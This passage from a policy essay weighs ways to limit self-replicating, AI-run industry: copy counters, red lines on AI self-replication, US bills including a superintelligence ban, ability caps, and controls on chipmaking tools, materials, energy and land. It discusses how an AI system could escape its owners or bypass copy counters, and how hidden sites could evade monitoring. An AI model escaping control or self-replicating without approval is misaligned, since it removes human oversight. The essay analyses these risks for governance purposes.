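Encryption works well against accidents, but it doesn't stop an owner who has the key or an AI system that can write a new description without the counter. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most built-in controls, and suggests active monitoring as a second defence. For a compute cap, such monitoring would mean searching for hidden sites again.

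Sitaker adds three safeguards that depend less on software. Designers could make the smallest self-copying unit more than a metre across, so that there are far fewer units to go wrong. Copying could require a person to do one step, such as filling a hopper or fitting a final fuse, although this fails once robots can do that step. Designers could also make two kinds of machine, each able to build only the other, so that neither can multiply unless someone runs both together. Regulators could apply this last idea to industry by licensing robot factories and machine-tool factories separately. An owner who secretly held both would defeat the rule, but inspectors would need to find only one of them.

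### Red lines and the superintelligence bill

Proposals about AI replication mostly concern software. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed several "red lines" that no developer should cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and gave autonomous self-replication as an example.

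A rule like this targets an AI system that escapes its owners. It would not stop a government that deliberately automated its chip factories, because the government would have approved every step. Drafters could extend the rule to hardware by adopting Jacobstein's definition of an autonomous replicator, but an industry spread over many specialised plants might contain no single plant that met it.

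American bills also mention replication. Representative Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* aims to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it. Josh Hawley's September 2025 Senate bill would have the government summarise its test results on self-replication and other behaviour. The first bill groups replication with self-preservation and the second with scheming, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of software. Congress came closer to hardware in 2003, when the House passed a bill calling for a study of self-replicating nanoscale machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, which researchers had already demonstrated.

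The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further but has not become law. In their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

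The pause relies on a fixed training threshold, so better training methods would weaken it, but the bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" does not depend on compute. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the text lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of them. Reason names automating AI research and hacking, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

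These five traits don't include self-replication, making hardware or running machines without people. The bill's general definition might still cover those abilities, because it includes any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A regulator could argue that an AI-run chip factory qualifies, since it would supply the computing power for larger training runs. The bill would be much clearer if it listed physical autonomy.

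A ban on possession would also help inspectors who found a hidden workshop, because they would only have to show that its AI had a forbidden trait, however many chips it used. But such a ban could be very broad. Reason objects that it would outlaw existing models, since the sponsors say today's models can hack computers and automate AI research. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. That bill would be easier to pass but would probably not cover robot-run factories.

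### Limits on ability

Some AI developers also want to limit the abilities of AI systems directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

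They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of eight, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A limit on perplexity applies to the finished model, so it would not weaken as training became more efficient, unlike a cap on training compute.

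Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. This last objection matters especially for physical work, because robots learn largely from recordings and practice. A system could therefore become very good at repairing servers without getting any better at predicting text.

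A limit on physical autonomy would fit the problem better. For example, developers could agree not to release a system that kept a test workshop running for more than 30 days without help. Regulators could enforce either kind of limit only on models they can test, and the owner of a hidden site would not submit one. The limits could still slow known companies, and therefore anyone who copies or steals their models.

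### Tools, materials, energy, land and robots

Chipmaking tools are the best physical control point after chips. A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of the advanced lithography and deposition machines, so those three governments could control them through export licences. China would control its own machines. The tools are large and need regular servicing, so their makers have reason to track each one. Their records would show if a machine went missing, but not if someone else built one.

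The control would have to be very strict, because one machine is enough for a small batch. Matching 16 H100s takes about 47 wafers of 28-nanometre chips. If each wafer needed 40 exposures and a machine handled 200 wafers an hour, it could print them all in less than ten hours. Regular inspections could miss that, so the machine would need a tamper-evident log of its work. Makers could also build in a licence that expires, a form of designed dependence that would be harder to bypass than most because the owner would also lose the maker's spare parts.

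High-purity materials are a weaker control point. Jacobstein observes that controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because fissile material is scarce, whereas nanotechnology could use carbon, which is abundant. Purified silicon is scarcer than carbon, but an evader needs little of it. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so 47 of them weigh about six kilograms. Even the 3,800 wafers needed with 250-nanometre chips weigh less than half a tonne. The companies that make wafers and light-sensitive coatings could report unusual customers, but they would hardly notice an order that small, and would be more likely to notice a growing industry's steady purchases.

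Restricting ordinary minerals would achieve even less. Binder calculates that mining makes up only about 1% of output in an automated economy, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth.

Power companies and fuel suppliers could enforce limits on energy. Satellites could detect a data centre that broke the rules only if it used more than about 10 megawatts. Energy limits could have more effect on a whole country than on a single data centre. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one year to double in size. That would give other countries roughly twice as long to respond.

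Planning authorities control land and construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards on AI. Satellite images can show new buildings, so open violations would be easy to detect. But an evader could put servers or robots in an existing warehouse, and a moratorium on data centres would not apply to a chip factory.

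Governments could also register robots, as they register cars, and license highly automated factories. Robot makers would report sales, and national regulators would keep the list. A few unregistered robots inside a building would be almost impossible to detect, and robots built by other robots might never appear on the list. Large automated factories would be easier to find, because a company that ships many goods but pays hardly any wages would stand out in tax records, although those records would not reveal a secret workshop that sold nothing.

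Nobody has tried any of these limits against a site that maintains itself, so the ratings in the table are judgements.

| Limit | Against repair | Against scavenging | Against fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast control | Strong while robots need the signal | Strong while robots need the signal | Strong while robots need the signal |
| Designed dependence | Weak, because a small stock of parts lasts for years | Weak, because other machines contain the part | Strong until someone makes or replaces the part |
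| Copy counters | None | None | Strong against accidents, weak against owners |
| Red lines on replication | None | None | Weak unless they cover hardware |
| Ban on precursor traits | Weak unless it covers physical work | Weak unless it covers physical work | Moderate, by slowing progress in AI |
| Limits on ability | Weak, because existing AI may be enough | Weak, because existing AI may be enough | Moderate for known developers |
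| Chipmaking tools | None | None | Strong while few can make them |
| High-purity materials | None | None | Weak for small batches, moderate for steady output |
| Energy | Weak below 10 megawatts | Weak below 10 megawatts | Moderate, because growth needs power |
| Land and construction | None in existing buildings | None in existing buildings | Moderate for new plants |
| Registers of robots and automated factories | Weak, because a site needs few robots | Weak, because a site needs few robots | Moderate for large plants |

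Most of the useful limits restrict fabrication. Only broadcast control works well against repair and scavenging, but a capable robot could also escape it most easily. If officials lose count of existing chips, these limits will do little to shrink the hidden stock, but controls on tools could still keep it from growing indefinitely.

### Lost growth, surveillance and the pull to defect

The broadest limits would prevent the most economic growth. Binder writes that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that full automation could make this possible within a decade or so. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, so once the boom was under way, a five-year delay would forgo an eightfold increase in output.

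Limits on chipmaking tools would sacrifice much less of the benefit of automation than a general ban on robots, because most industries could still automate. The loss would grow if robot makers later ran short of processors. Designed dependence would also preserve most of the benefit, but it would give power to whoever supplied the missing part. A state that relied on a rival for that part would have a strong reason to learn to make it, as China is now doing with lithography machines.

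Measures that try to find small sites would increase surveillance the most. Checking every business that draws 100 kilowatts, or every household with a robot, would give officials a detailed view of ordinary life. Tool logs would be less intrusive because they involve few companies, but they could expose trade secrets. According to Foresight's guidelines, overly strict rules could also drive research underground.

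Binder gives a reason to accept some of these drawbacks. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A state whose machines supplied its revenue and its army could ignore its people, as some oil-rich states already do. Limits on automation might preserve citizens' power, but they could weaken it if the same state ran the surveillance.

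The temptation to defect from a ban may be the hardest problem to manage, and it would last as long as the ban did. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and Binder notes that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Foresight's guidelines similarly say that a 99.99% effective ban on nanotechnology would leave its development to the 0.01% who ignored it.

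That argument is strongest for technologies that a small group can develop from common materials. Jacobstein contrasts the treaty against biological weapons, which was violated on a massive scale from the start, with limits on nuclear weapons, which have been partly effective. As long as advanced chipmaking depends on scarce tools, it is closer to the nuclear case. A country that openly abandoned the limits would also need time to build a lead. Because growth starts slowly in Binder's model, a fourfold increase in electricity generation would take about six years, not two. In that time, other members could see the new power stations and factories and respond.

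Jacobstein suggests that treaties may become easier to verify when the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect. Members of an agreement would have that advantage at first, because they would control most of the best AI and the largest data centres. They could lose the advantage if a state secretly trained a better model while the members kept to the cap.
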